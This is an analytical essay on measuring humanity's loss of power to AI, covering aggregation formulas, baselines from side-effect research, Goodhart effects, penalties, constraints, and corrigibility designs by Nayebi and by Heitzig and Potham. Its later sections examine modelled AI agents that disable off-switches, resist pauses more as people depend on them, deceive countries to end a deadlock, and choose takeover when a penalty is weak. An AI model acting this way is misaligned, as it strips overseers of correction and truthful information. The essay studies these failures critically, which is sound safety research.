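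We could instead protect the last choice directly by setting a floor that nobody may fall below, much as Nussbaum's thresholds do, and use a low ξ for people above it. This would violate the discount axiom, because a uniform reduction in capabilities could push one person below the floor but not another, which might reverse the ranking of two situations. Heitzig and Potham's reason for the axiom is that uncertainty that makes every goal less likely by the same factor shouldn't change what an AI does. Giving up this convenient property seems better than choosing between a measure that permits a person's ruin and one that is dominated by a single unfortunate case.

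Another drawback of P is that it doesn't depend on who has power. Suppose half the population has nothing, and an AI takes everything the other half has and gives it to them. P is unchanged. This anonymity is reasonable for comparing two possible societies, but as a record of disempowerment it leaves out the billions of people who have just lost control of their lives. A report on a real change should therefore include how many people lost power and how much they lost, as well as the aggregate.

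### Who counts

All these sums need a list of people. Heitzig and Potham discuss who counts as human in a single sentence in each of their papers, saying they expect the question to cause difficulties when the measure is applied on a very large scale. The answer directly affects P because everyone on the list adds a positive amount to the sum. Removing anyone therefore raises P, and removing the least powerful person raises it most.

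If three people have 1 bit, 1 bit and 0 bits of power, then at ξ = 1 the sum is 2 and P is −1. If the powerless person dies and is removed from the list, the sum falls to 1 and P rises to 0. Averaging would not solve the problem, since the average would improve too. Heitzig and Potham's formulas avoid it by using a fixed set of people, but if someone calculated P each year from a list of living people, P would rise after some deaths. The list has to include everyone alive at the start of the comparison, and those who die have to stay on it with whatever power the measure assigns to the dead.

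An organization that wanted a good score could also define humanity narrowly. A government might leave out prisoners, stateless people or patients with dementia on the grounds that reliable data are hard to get. P would rise even if nothing had changed for them. The people who are easiest to leave out often have the least power, so omitting them would raise P more than omitting the same number of people at random.

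In some harder cases, the difficulty lies in the measure itself. A baby can do almost nothing to reach a goal, so its C depends on what its parents will do and on how far ahead we look. The behaviour model would have to predict what the baby would do if it wanted a career in medicine, which is hardly a meaningful question for the next ten years. We could count children through their guardians, but then a guardian's gain would count as the child's. Severe dementia raises a similar problem, except that the person may never again be able to choose alone.

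AI systems could also appear on the list if people came to regard some of them as persons. Each would have the same weight as a human with equal power. A company that ran a billion copies of a system with 0 bits of power could then bring P close to −30 at ξ = 1, however powerful everyone else was. If the copies were very powerful instead, they would leave P nearly unchanged, as the axiom about all-powerful people requires. Since P is meant to measure what humanity retains, there is a good case for counting only humans and reporting on AI systems separately. This is a decision about the purpose of the measure and doesn't settle whether AI systems matter morally.

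## Compared with what, and over how long

With a list of people and a rule for combining their powers, we can calculate a number such as P for any one situation. To tell whether power has been lost, we need a second number to compare it with. Researchers who design side-effect penalties also have to choose a comparison, which they call the baseline. Their options carry over to a whole civilization, though most need some reinterpretation.

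| Baseline | For one AI agent | For a civilization with many AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| One step of inaction | The agent skips its latest action | Every developer pauses new releases for a month |
| Prolonged inaction | The agent has done nothing since it started | A worldwide moratorium from some chosen date |
| AI never switched on | The designers never deployed the agent | A history in which nobody built a certain system, or any system of its kind |
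| Random reference policy | The agent picks its actions at random | Developers and governments pick at random among the courses open to them |
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Human power in a base year, such as 2020 |
| Fixed minimum | A set level of attainable utility | A level of power owed to everyone, whatever would have happened otherwise |

### How baselines go wrong for a single agent

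*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested the starting state and both kinds of inaction as baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Agents with an AUP penalty and a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

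If the baseline is inaction, the agent leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. Using prolonged inaction as the baseline causes a different problem. In a second world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it over the edge. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. If we replace the vase with a dying patient, the agent has a reason to cure the patient and then undo the cure.

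AUP avoids this by comparing the agent's latest action with one step of inaction, so each effect counts only once and the agent gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that is still falling, the agent must also predict what would follow if it did nothing from then on. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) shows that the agent may still have no reason to prevent a delayed effect once it has been penalized for it. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase in the hall. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. Similarly, a car that has accelerated keeps rolling by default, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake at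 a red light.

For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that the comparison start from the beginning of the task. To stop the agent from undoing its own work, designers can keep rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this and consider the problem unsolved. A reward large enough to protect the result may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm, some tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done has a reason to avoid shutdown.

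Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an AI is driving on a winding road, inaction means a crash. An agent compared with that baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. A random reference policy is useful when none of the available actions amounts to doing nothing, but random steering also ends in a crash, so almost any driver looks good by comparison. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. He also liked the idea of comparing each outcome with the current state, but thought it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. If the agent is running now, being switched off would count as a huge change.

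Another commenter asked whether the baseline should reflect what ought to happen, since sometimes the default is that a pedestrian dies. Krakovna answered that the baseline only has to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. That is sensible for deciding what to blame on a machine, but the events it filters out may largely determine how much power people still have.

### When no single actor can do nothing

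One step of inaction is ambiguous for a civilization. It could mean that everyone stops for a month, or that everyone carries on as planned. These are very different for an AI industry that has data centres under construction, contracts in force and rival firms at work. A government that doesn't intervene is choosing to let everyone carry on, and imposing a pause is a very large action.

The length of the pause matters too. Each new system might leave people with 99% of the power they would have had if developers had not released it. A test that allows a 2% loss would pass every release, but after a hundred releases people would have about 37% of the power they started with.

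Switching AI off today is also very different from never having built it, as in the town whose old pumps had rusted. To detect this kind of dependence on AI, we have to compare the present with a history in which people kept their own skills and equipment. Nobody can observe that history, and the earlier it diverges from ours, the more of it we have to guess.

When there are several developers, we also have to decide whose AI is switched off in the baseline. Suppose human power is 10 on some agreed scale and would stay there if nobody built advanced AI. Five developers build it, and human power falls to 3. If any one of them had stayed out, the other four would have lowered it to 2, because people would have had fewer suppliers and so less bargaining power. Each developer can truthfully claim that its own AI raised human power from 2 to 3, even though the five together lowered it from 10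 to 3.

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide up a joint effect like this. To calculate it, we imagine the developers joining one at a time, take the change that each one causes on joining, and average over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the joint effect, and developers in the same position get equal shares, so here each is responsible for a loss of 1.4. The drawback is that we would have to guess the level of human power for every combination of developers, which is 32 combinations for five developers and about a million for twenty. It is simpler to judge what has happened to humanity by switching off all five at once, and to divide the blame later.

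### A fall from 10 to 3

Even without rivals, an AI can pass a test that compares human power with what it would be without the AI, yet fail one that compares it with human power now. Suppose human power is 10 now and would fall to 2 without the AI, perhaps because of a war that the AI would prevent. With the AI it falls to 3, because the AI prevents the war but keeps most of the control for itself.

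| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Human power with the AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI never switched on | 2 | 3 | Passes, with a gain of 1 |
| Starting state | 10 | 3 | Fails, with a loss of 7 |
| Fixed minimum of 5 | 5 | 3 | Fails, 2 below the minimum |

All three verdicts are correct, but each rests on a different comparison. The gain of 1 is the effect of switching the AI on. The loss of 7 is the change people have lived through, and they would be unlikely to accept a report that mentioned only the gain. The table also leaves out what else the AI could have done. If it could have prevented the war and then handed back control, with people at 9, its behaviour left them 6 lower than they could have been, and none of the three baselines shows this.

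Turner noticed an extreme version of this when he proposed non-obstruction. If an unfriendly AI is about to kill everyone anyway, a second AI that kills everyone first is not obstructive. Human power is 0 whether or not the second AI is on, so it passes the "AI off" test. It would fail the starting-state test, but so would an AI that did everything it could to save people and was too late.

Turner's other example is a friendly AI whose activation sets off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents. This AI fails both tests, and Turner accepted that because he defined obstruction by what an AI actually causes, whatever its intentions. Using forecasts gives a different answer. If the chance of such an accident was one in a million and people's power would otherwise have risen from 10 to 11, their expected power at the time of the decision was about 10.99999, so switching the AI on was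 a good decision even though the result was terrible. A regulator needs the forecast to decide whether to license a system, but a history of human power should be based on what actually happened.

Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world, any action changes the details of everything that follows, down to the weather. If we compared two histories detail by detail, moving a chair would seem to have an enormous impact. Using forecasts to compare expected levels of power also avoids most of this problem, because we have no reason to think that moving a chair makes hurricanes more likely.

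A fixed minimum is the easiest baseline to apply to a civilization because it requires no alternative history. It also works whichever developer is responsible, and Heitzig and Potham mention minimum levels as a possible constraint on an AI. But it misses every loss above the minimum, such as a fall from 10 to 5. Someone also has to choose the minimum and change it whenever a finer division of goals raises everybody's score. It is probably best to publish at least two comparisons, one with a base year and one with a world without advanced AI, and to add a minimum for the people with the least power.

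### Counting gains as well as losses

If an AI cures a disease and raises patients' attainable utility from 2 to 8, an AUP-style penalty on people's abilities would treat the cure as an impact of 6, the same as an epidemic that lowered it from 8 to 2. The alternative is to count only decreases. Krakovna and colleagues write both versions in one formula:

deviation = Σ w × f(V in the baseline − V now)

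The sum is over goals, and w is each goal's weight. If f(d) = |d|, every change counts. If f(d) = max(d, 0), only positive values of d count, so the cure counts as zero and the epidemic as 6.

Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a world with an off-switch, using a prolonged-inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, much like the factory robot that hides to avoid shutdown. Agents penalized for all changes left the switch alone, but the researchers warn that such penalties also get in the way of desirable changes.

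This drawback is smaller when the abilities being measured are people's. An AI that disables its off-switch reduces people's ability to achieve any goal that requires stopping the AI. A measure that counts only people's losses can therefore still detect this kind of power-seeking, provided the goal set includes such goals and the model predicts the consequences.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, use such a rule to make an agent take account of others in its environment. When the agent finishes its task, it receives extra reward of

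Σ P(V) × min(V(end), V(start))

Each V is a possible way of valuing states on behalf of the others, and P(V) is its probability. The agent loses reward if the others end up worse off than at the start, but it gains nothing by making them better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that the agent might still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. For example, if one V covers a whole village, the agent could burn down one family's barn and build a better one for their neighbours.

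Counting only decreases also leaves out changes that a report on humanity should include. If AI doubled people's power over twenty years and then halved it, a comparison with the start would show no loss. A vaccination programme that protected a million children but closed one small clinic would appear only as the closure of a clinic. Publishing gains and losses as separate totals would be more informative.

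### Adding up the years

Each of these comparisons is made at a single date, and the choice of date can decide the result. An AI that makes people more powerful for ten years and helpless afterwards would pass any of these tests in its fifth year. For non-obstruction, Turner suggested a period such as a year, before another powerful AI changes everything, but that is too short to detect a slow loss of skills.

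Heitzig and Potham include the whole future. They first combine the years within one possible future into a number T, and then combine the possible futures into their long-term measure L:

T = −log₂ Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ)

L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)]

Pₜ is aggregate human power t years from now, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. The formula has the same form as the one for P, with years in place of people, so years with little power dominate the result. In the examples below, η and ρ are 1 unless stated otherwise.

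The parameter η > 0 is the aversion to uneven power over time. For example, over two years without discounting, if P is 3 in both years, the sum is ⅛ + ⅛ = ¼, and T is 2. If P is 0 in one year and 6 in the other, the sum is about 1.02, and T is about −0.02. P totals 6 in both cases, but in the second, the powerless year cancels nearly all the benefit of the other year.

Aversion to uncertainty works in much the same way and depends on ρ, which is also greater than 0. Suppose T has equal chances of being 0 or 6. The average is 3, but at ρ = 1 this gamble is worth only as much as a certain T of about 1, and at ρ = 2 only as much as a certain T of 0.5. Heitzig and Potham chose both aversions, though their axioms also allow formulas that are neutral towards unevenness or risk, or that favour it.

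The discount factor γ in T applies to years and is separate from the one in C. Heitzig and Potham derive it from an axiom of impatience, by which moving power to an earlier year is always an improvement. A yearly factor of 0.99 sounds mild, but for a year five centuries away the weight is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

Suppose P would otherwise stay at 3 forever. A permanent fall to 0 lowers T by 3 bits if it happens now, but by only 0.06 bits if it happens in 500 years. A fall to 0 that lasts only this year lowers T more than the permanent fall in 500 years. With a factor of 0.999, the weight after 500 years would be about 61%, so whether the distant future matters depends largely on the factor's third decimal place.

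Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to discourage disempowerment in the far future too, because a delay that affects all goals alike doesn't change which action the AI chooses. That doesn't help in this example, because the 500 years before the loss add the same large amount to both sums, which makes the difference between them small relative to the sums.

One justification for discounting is that the future may never arrive. Krakovna and colleagues interpret the discount factor in their method as the probability that the process continues for another step. At 0.99 a year, the 0.7% would be the chance that there is still a future after 500 years, and the chance of an end within a century would be 63%. If this is the reason for discounting, γ should reflect our best estimate of the danger. If AI changes the danger, that change belongs in the possible futures that E averages over, because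 a fixed γ can't represent it.

The order of the two sums also matters. Suppose Anna has 0 bits and Ben has 6 bits for two years, or they swap places after the first year. P is the same in every year, so T can't distinguish a permanent underclass from taking turns. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's years first and then the people. At ξ = 2, without discounting, it gives about −2.0 if Anna is powerless throughout and −1.0 if they swap. A record of who has lost power needs this alternative, but Heitzig and Potham prefer to combine people first, partly because that gives a figure for the present and partly because it is customary in climate economics.

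### Losses that nobody can reverse

A figure for one year can't show whether a loss is permanent. A storm that cuts off a country's electricity may reduce people's ability to achieve their goals that year as much as the death of the last engineers who understood the grid, but the storm damage can be repaired. L reflects the difference because a permanent loss recurs in every later year. With γ at 0.99, a permanent loss counts about ten times as much as an equal yearly loss that lasts ten years. Without discounting, over a thousand years, it would count a hundred times as much.

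However, many irreversible changes are people getting what they want. Suppose a woman has saved enough for either a boat or a college course, and consider only these two goals. Before she chooses, she has 1 bit of power. Once she buys the boat, one goal is achieved and the other is out of reach, so she has 0 bits. If the baseline is her starting state, the measure counts her purchase as a loss, much as the agent in the restaurant counted it as a loss when the sushi was eaten. If the baseline is a world without the AI in which she would have bought the boat on the same day, the loss disappears. Forbidding irreversible choices would not help her, because a person can't attain a goal without being allowed to use the option that leads to it.

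The case is different when people use up options that belong to others. If a country votes to hand its courts to an AI irrevocably, the voters use up their own choice and also take it from their grandchildren, who had no vote. Comparing this outcome with a world without AI would show the grandchildren's loss only if the comparison included people born after the vote.

Future people are hard to include because the decisions that affect how much power they have also affect who is born. Climate choices likewise influence both how well future generations live and which people exist, a recurring problem in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*. AI would presumably change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations the world with AI would contain different individuals from the world without it. If the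 test is whether the AI has made any particular person less powerful, none of these later individuals would count as a victim, even if they all had hardly any power.

We can avoid this by comparing positions instead of individuals. P is suited to that because it doesn't depend on who has the power. Every extra person lowers P, though, so it falls by 1 bit if the population doubles and everyone has the same power as before. Extra years also lower L. If P is 3 every year for ever, L is about −3.6 at γ = 0.99. If the world ends after fifty years and the sum stops there, L is about −2.3, so the shorter history scores higher. The sum therefore has to run over a fixed number of years, with the years after an extinction counted as years of no power.

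We can measure much of what matters without solving every problem of population ethics. We could compare what thirty-year-olds can do in 2030, 2080 and 2130, with and without advanced AI. We could also publish how many thirty-year-olds there are in each case, so that readers don't mistake a small, powerful generation for an improvement on a large one.

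## What happens when an AI is made to act on the measure

So far the measure has been a figure for people to read. Developers could also build it into an AI system, so that a predicted change in people's power affects what the system does. They could use it as a penalty, so that any loss of power counts against the AI's score on some other task. They could use it as a constraint that rules out every plan that would reduce people's power by more than a set amount. Or they could make it the objective, so that the AI's only task is to raise people's power.

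Suppose an AI has to shorten a hospital's waiting lists and considers five plans. Each plan gets a task score from 0 to 1, and the penalty and the constraint apply only to losses of power.

| Plan | Task score | Change in patients' power | Score after penalty, λ = 0.1 | Score after penalty, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teach patients to manage minor conditions | 0.1 | +3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
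| Reschedule appointments | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Merge the clinics | 0.7 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Take over all medical decisions | 1 | −20 | −1 | 0.8 |

When the penalty's weight λ is 0.1, the AI merges the clinics. When λ is 0.01, it takes over, because the gain on the task outweighs the penalty. If a constraint forbids losses above 2, it merges the clinics no matter how well a takeover would score. If its objective is patients' power, it teaches the patients and leaves the waiting lists much as they were.

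### When the figure becomes a target

A measure can describe outcomes well until a capable system starts to optimise it. In the example of the woman with 1,024 wallpaper colours and a vote on the constitution, her score might follow her real options fairly closely in ordinary life, because nobody invents colours to raise it. An AI rewarded for the score would look for the easiest way to add one bit to it, and doubling the number of colours is much easier than getting her a say in another important decision.

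*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a measure correlates with what people want, maximising the measure may not maximise what they want. For example, several towns might each split their budget evenly between services, which the measure covers, and courts, which it omits. Richer towns have more of both, so the measure ranks the towns perfectly. But an AI that controlled a town's budget and maximised the measure would spend the whole budget on services and nothing on courts.

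Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Their AI maximises a score that rises with some of the things people care about and leaves out the rest. If the process converges, everything the score omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted item were any higher, the AI could still take a little more from it to raise an item the score includes.

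The damage may not show at first. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers a one-dimensional world in which the state that scores highest on the AI's measure is the worst one for people. Under weak optimisation, the probabilities of different outcomes fluctuate. As optimisation gets stronger, all the probability ends up on the worst state.

Not every measure fails like this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment, and recommends testing a measure under the pressures it will face in use. So evidence that a human-power score agreed with historians' judgements of past societies would be a good reason to publish the score but a poor reason to let an AI maximise it. Using the score as a penalty or constraint puts less pressure on it than maximising it does, because the AI then gains from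 an error only when the error makes a plan that helps with its task look less harmful than it is.

### How strong a penalty should be

The hospital AI's choice depends on λ, and the designers can't calculate a safe value without knowing which plans the AI will find. Turner has argued that they may not need to, because they can start with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then relax it in small steps until the AI is useful. This works if, as the penalty weakens, an acceptable plan scores highest for the AI well before a catastrophic one does.

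Let m be the impact of the most impactful acceptable plan, and suppose every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10m. A catastrophic plan can score at most 1 more than doing nothing, so the AI prefers doing nothing to any catastrophic plan until λ falls below 0.1/m. Suppose also that the best acceptable plan scores at least 0.3 more than any plan too weak to be useful. The AI then prefers it to all the weak plans once λ is below 0.3/m. Between these two values, the AI chooses an acceptable plan. Designers who lower λ by dividing it by less than three at each step can't skip this range.

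In the table, m is 2, so the range runs from 0.15 down to 0.05. The guarantee is conservative here, since the takeover becomes the best plan only when λ is below about 0.017.

The ratio doesn't determine which λ the designers should try first. If the penalty is too weak at that λ, the AI may choose a catastrophic plan immediately. Turner suggests calibrating the penalty with something trivial, such as the impact of making one paperclip. The designers could start with a λ at which the penalty for that much impact cancels the highest possible task score.

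It is hard to see how anyone could know the ratio for a whole society. Turner accepts that arguments about it will be informal, though he thinks they at least concern the right quantity. One difficulty is that the ratio depends on how we combine different people's power. With eight billion people at 10 bits each and ξ = 1, a plan that makes 2% of everybody's goals unattainable, which might be acceptable in a good cause, lowers aggregate human power P by 0.029. A plan that takes every choice from 100,000 people lowers it by only 0.018. The catastrophic plan has the smaller impact, so no value of λ would give the acceptable plan the lower penalty. With ξ = 3, taking every choice from even one person lowers P more than the 2% loss for everyone does.

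Relaxing the penalty step by step also depends on designers being able to see the results of one setting before they try the next. With a factory robot, that might take an afternoon. If an AI gradually makes a country's doctors dependent on it, the benefits appear in the first year and the loss of skills perhaps twenty years later. By then the designers would have relaxed the penalty several times because the early results were good.

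### Constraints and ranked objectives

A constraint avoids the need to set a price on human power. Heitzig and Potham suggest permitting an action only if the future it leads to is at least as good, by their long-term measure L, as keeping P at its present level for ever. In terms of the sum inside L, with η and ρ at 1, the test is

expected Σ γᵗ 2^(−Pₜ) ≤ 2^(−P now)/(1 − γ)

The test can accept a temporary fall in P while ruling out a temporary rise that ends with P permanently at 0. If P is now 3 and γ is 0.99, the right-hand side is 12.5. A plan that lowers P to 2 for ten years and then raises it permanently to 4 gives a left-hand side of about 8, so it passes. A plan that raises P to 4 for twenty years and then leaves it permanently at 0 gives about 83, so it fails.

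However, if a war is going to reduce people's power whatever the AI does, every action may break the rule, including doing nothing. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem for a simpler rule, under which L must never fall. Designers would need a fallback, such as choosing the least bad action, and the AI would then be maximising the measure after all.

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, builds constraints into the AI's objective by ranking them. The AI in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has five separate objectives, from most to least important:

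1. Deference: it scores +1 for waiting for human approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses score if it changes the chance that its off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it scores +1 if everything it tells people is true, given its observations and the state of the world, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: it incurs a version of the AUP penalty.
5. The ordinary task.

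Nayebi keeps the rewards separate because, as he proves, maximising a single reward can't give an AI all the properties of corrigibility in every world. In his counterexamples, disasters can earn the AI some reward, whereas shutdown earns it nothing. The AI can also rewire its own reward.

The original AUP penalty assumes that the agent knows the state of the world. Nayebi's version uses the agent's beliefs instead:

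penalty = average over i of |E(uᵢ after doing nothing) − E(uᵢ after acting)|

Each uᵢ is an auxiliary utility between 0 and 1, and E is the value the agent expects given what it has observed. For example, u might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The agent might be 90% sure that the switch will work if the agent does nothing, and 60% sure if the agent reroutes a cable. Rerouting the cable then contributes 0.3. The 2025 version of the paper compared each action with a frozen world, but the 2026 version uses one step of inaction as the baseline, as AUP does.

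The ranking comes from the weights on the five scores. If the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest side effect that has to matter is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval then lowers the weighted total by 68 compared with waiting. Truthfulness, caution and the task together can make up at most 67 of that, so the AI waits however well it could score on the task.

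For a single round, Nayebi proves that an AI that maximises these scores perfectly will wait for approval whenever it can, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and cause no side effects that the penalty covers. If the AI has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the chance that it breaks one of these rules is at most a constant times the error. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so an error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of up to 11%. Wider gaps relative to the error would lower this limit. To guarantee that the AI also benefits people, Nayebi needs the vigilance and caution conditions from Carey and Everitt.

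Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds and to any copies the AI creates, but only under very restrictive conditions. Each safety margin, such as the 1 by which 68 exceeds 67, has to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the ranking makes the sum of the weights more than 4.5 times the fourth weight, so γ has to be below 0.1. At such a low γ, each further round multiplies the bound on failure by more than ten. The theorem is therefore of little use for an AI that plans years ahead.

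Two features make the design hard to apply to a society. The AI asks for approval of everything it does, which is reasonable for one assistant but not for thousands of systems that each act many times a second. The suggested auxiliary utilities concern the switch and the AI's own values, so they would not detect most losses of human power. Designers could put a measure of people's abilities in fourth place, but any loss above the threshold would block the task, and the hospital AI couldn't even reschedule appointments. Nayebi offers a variant that ignores changes below a chosen size. According to the 2025 version, the AI could still exploit errors in the learned scores, so safety depends on how good the data and evaluations are.

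### An AI whose objective is human power

Heitzig and Potham make human power the whole objective, but they don't want the AI to maximise it fully. Their AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term human power it expects from the action, in bits. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at large β it almost always chooses the highest-scoring action. They keep β finite because the AI's model may be wrong, and because the measure will almost certainly leave out some subtle aspects of power, which full maximisation could drive to very bad levels.

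This "soft maximisation" has limited benefits. Suppose a good plan has a Q of 3, and a harmful plan appears to have a Q of 4 because of an error in the model. The AI chooses the harmful plan 67% of the time at β = 1, and 97% of the time at β = 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation. A low β is safer in this case, but it is dangerous when the model is right and there are many bad options. If one good plan has a Q of 3 and a thousand bad ones have a Q of 0, the AI chooses the good plan 97% of the time at β = 5, but less than 1% of the time at β = 1.

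Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would probably do in several simple situations. One concerns how many options to offer somebody who makes mistakes. If the person follows the exponential choice rule from the railway station and each option fulfils a different goal, the best number is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β is now the person's. With ζ = 2 and β = 3 this gives 19, the size of the shorter menu in the earlier example. With β = 2 it gives only 6, so an AI that slightly underestimates people will withhold most of the options they could have handled. And since the score ignores which options the AI keeps, it could drop the option of hiring a different AI as readily as one more kind of soup.

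The AI also asks for confirmation, because an order may be a mistake. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person orders one of two actions, and the AI obeys once the person has given the same answer in a set number of rounds. If the answers differ, the rounds start again. With a 10% error rate per round and a discount factor of 0.99, two rounds are best, an order and one confirmation.

| Rounds | Chance that the AI ends up doing the wrong thing | Goal-attainment capability C |
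|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.958 |

A third round prevents a few more mistakes, but the added delay outweighs that benefit. The AI doesn't keep asking forever, because a person whose orders it never carried out would have no power over the result. In the model, errors in different rounds are independent. If the person has instead misunderstood the choice and gives the same wrong answer each time, a second round lowers C from 0.891 to 0.882.

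Commitments help people too, as the ticket barrier example shows. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a perfectly rational person, an AI does at least as well by committing itself to what it would have done anyway. An AI that can offer only a few buttons would label each with a different behaviour, chosen so that most of the person's possible goals have a button that serves them well. The proof assumes that the AI maximises fully, which Heitzig and Potham advise against, and that there is only one person. With several people, a commitment to one may hinder another.

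### Resistance, deception and a growing gap

Heitzig and Potham also expect less welcome behaviour, such as an AI disabling the buttons that shut it down. In their model, a person has y bits of power with the AI's help and x bits without it. The AI can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, and it expects the person to press each with some fixed probability whenever that button works. A working button gives the person another choice, worth 1 bit. In most cases the AI leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. In an example with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, it also disables the pause button if the chance of a pause is above roughly one in eleven.

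The true threshold is probably much lower. The proof scores y bits of power as −y^(−ξη), whereas the formula for L scores them as −2^(−ξηy). If we use the latter with ξ and η at 1, the AI leaves the pause button working only if

γ × (chance of a pause) × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

For a gap of 10 bits, the chance has to be below about one in a thousand. Each further bit of help roughly halves how often the AI will tolerate being paused, so it resists pauses more strongly as people depend on it more.

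In this model, people press the buttons at random rather than because something has gone wrong, so the buttons have no value in it as a remedy for a faulty AI, which is their main purpose. It could help to make the AI assume a small chance that it will break down or start working against people, as Heitzig and Potham suggest. They propose this mainly to reduce dependence, but it should also give the AI a reason to keep its off-switches working.

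The AI might also mislead people about one another. In the border-protection deadlock, it could tell Italy that the Netherlands is about to switch to 5 million, and tell the Netherlands the same about Italy. If both believed it and switched, the deadlock would end and all six countries would be better off. Heitzig and Potham expect such manipulation where accurate beliefs would leave people less able to reach their goals. They suggest penalizing the AI for any difference between what people believe about others and what the AI predicts, but other gains could outweigh this penalty. Nayebi's ranking is stricter because it puts truthfulness above the task, but its truthfulness requirement rules out only false statements, so the caution penalty has to deter true but misleading ones.

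An AI that helps people can also end up with far more power than they have. If it does research and shares everything it finds, it may be the only one able to understand and use some of the results. Heitzig and Potham question whether this is a problem as long as people's power rises as well. Their reasoning, like Turner's answer about powerful AIs that help people, depends on the AI continuing to help, which their measure assumes.

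Heitzig and Potham defend all three behaviours by pointing out that the AI engages in them only when doing so increases aggregate human power as the AI measures it. This is a weak defence, because people most need to stop an AI, or to know the truth about it, when its measurements are wrong. They themselves call for independent experts to attack the whole approach, including its models of the world and of human behaviour.

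### Preserving power or increasing it

AUP and Nayebi's design discourage the AI from changing what is possible. Nayebi's AI keeps its off-switch as accessible as it would otherwise be and gains nothing by making it more accessible. Heitzig and Potham, by contrast, want an AI that expands people's abilities.

The best argument for increasing power is that many people have very little of it now. An AI that only preserved the present distribution would leave a prisoner locked up and a patient without a cure. It would also have no reason to act against a danger it hadn't caused, such as an epidemic. Heitzig and Potham add that several moral traditions support a duty to empower others, especially those with little power.

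The best argument for preserving power starts from what people want power for. A woman who spends $100 on dinner with friends has fewer options afterwards, and doesn't regret it. An AI that maximised her long-term power would serve her dinner if she ordered it, because dinner is one of her possible goals, but otherwise it would try to increase her bank balance. People value enjoyment and the avoidance of suffering for their own sake, so an AI that optimises only for their options has different aims for them than they have for themselves.

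Errors in the measure also matter more when an AI tries to increase it. Such an AI seeks out the situations with the highest scores, including those where the measure most overstates people's power. An AI with a different task and a constraint to preserve human power has no reason to seek high scores once it has satisfied the constraint. This seems to me the stronger consideration for a very capable system. Using a constraint doesn't rule out improvements, since people can ask the hospital AI to teach patients, and the constraint then limits what else it does.

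Heitzig and Potham mention such an arrangement, in which the AI helps whoever it works for while a constraint protects everyone's long-term power. Its weakness is that the benefits go to people who can instruct the AI. A patient with no influence over the hospital would keep whatever power she has, but nobody would ask the AI to give her more.

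## Results in small simulated worlds and whether they carry over

Researchers have tested several of these designs in simulated worlds, but apparently none on a real population. In a simulation, they can run the same situation with and without an AI and see exactly what changed. The earlier experiments test whether an agent that preserves its own abilities also avoids doing harm. More recent ones measure what happens to the abilities of simulated people.

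### Five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each with one opportunity to do harm.

| World | Task | Side effect to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach the goal square | Pushing a crate into a corner for good |
| Damage | Reach the goal square | Bumping into a human who paces back and forth |
| Correction | Reach the goal square | Disabling an off-switch |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back afterwards |
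| Interference | Reach the goal square | Stopping a pallet on its way to a human |

The agent can move in four directions or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it causes the side effect, the researchers deduct 2 from their record of its performance. The agent never observes this deduction, so only the AUP penalty can discourage it from causing the side effect.

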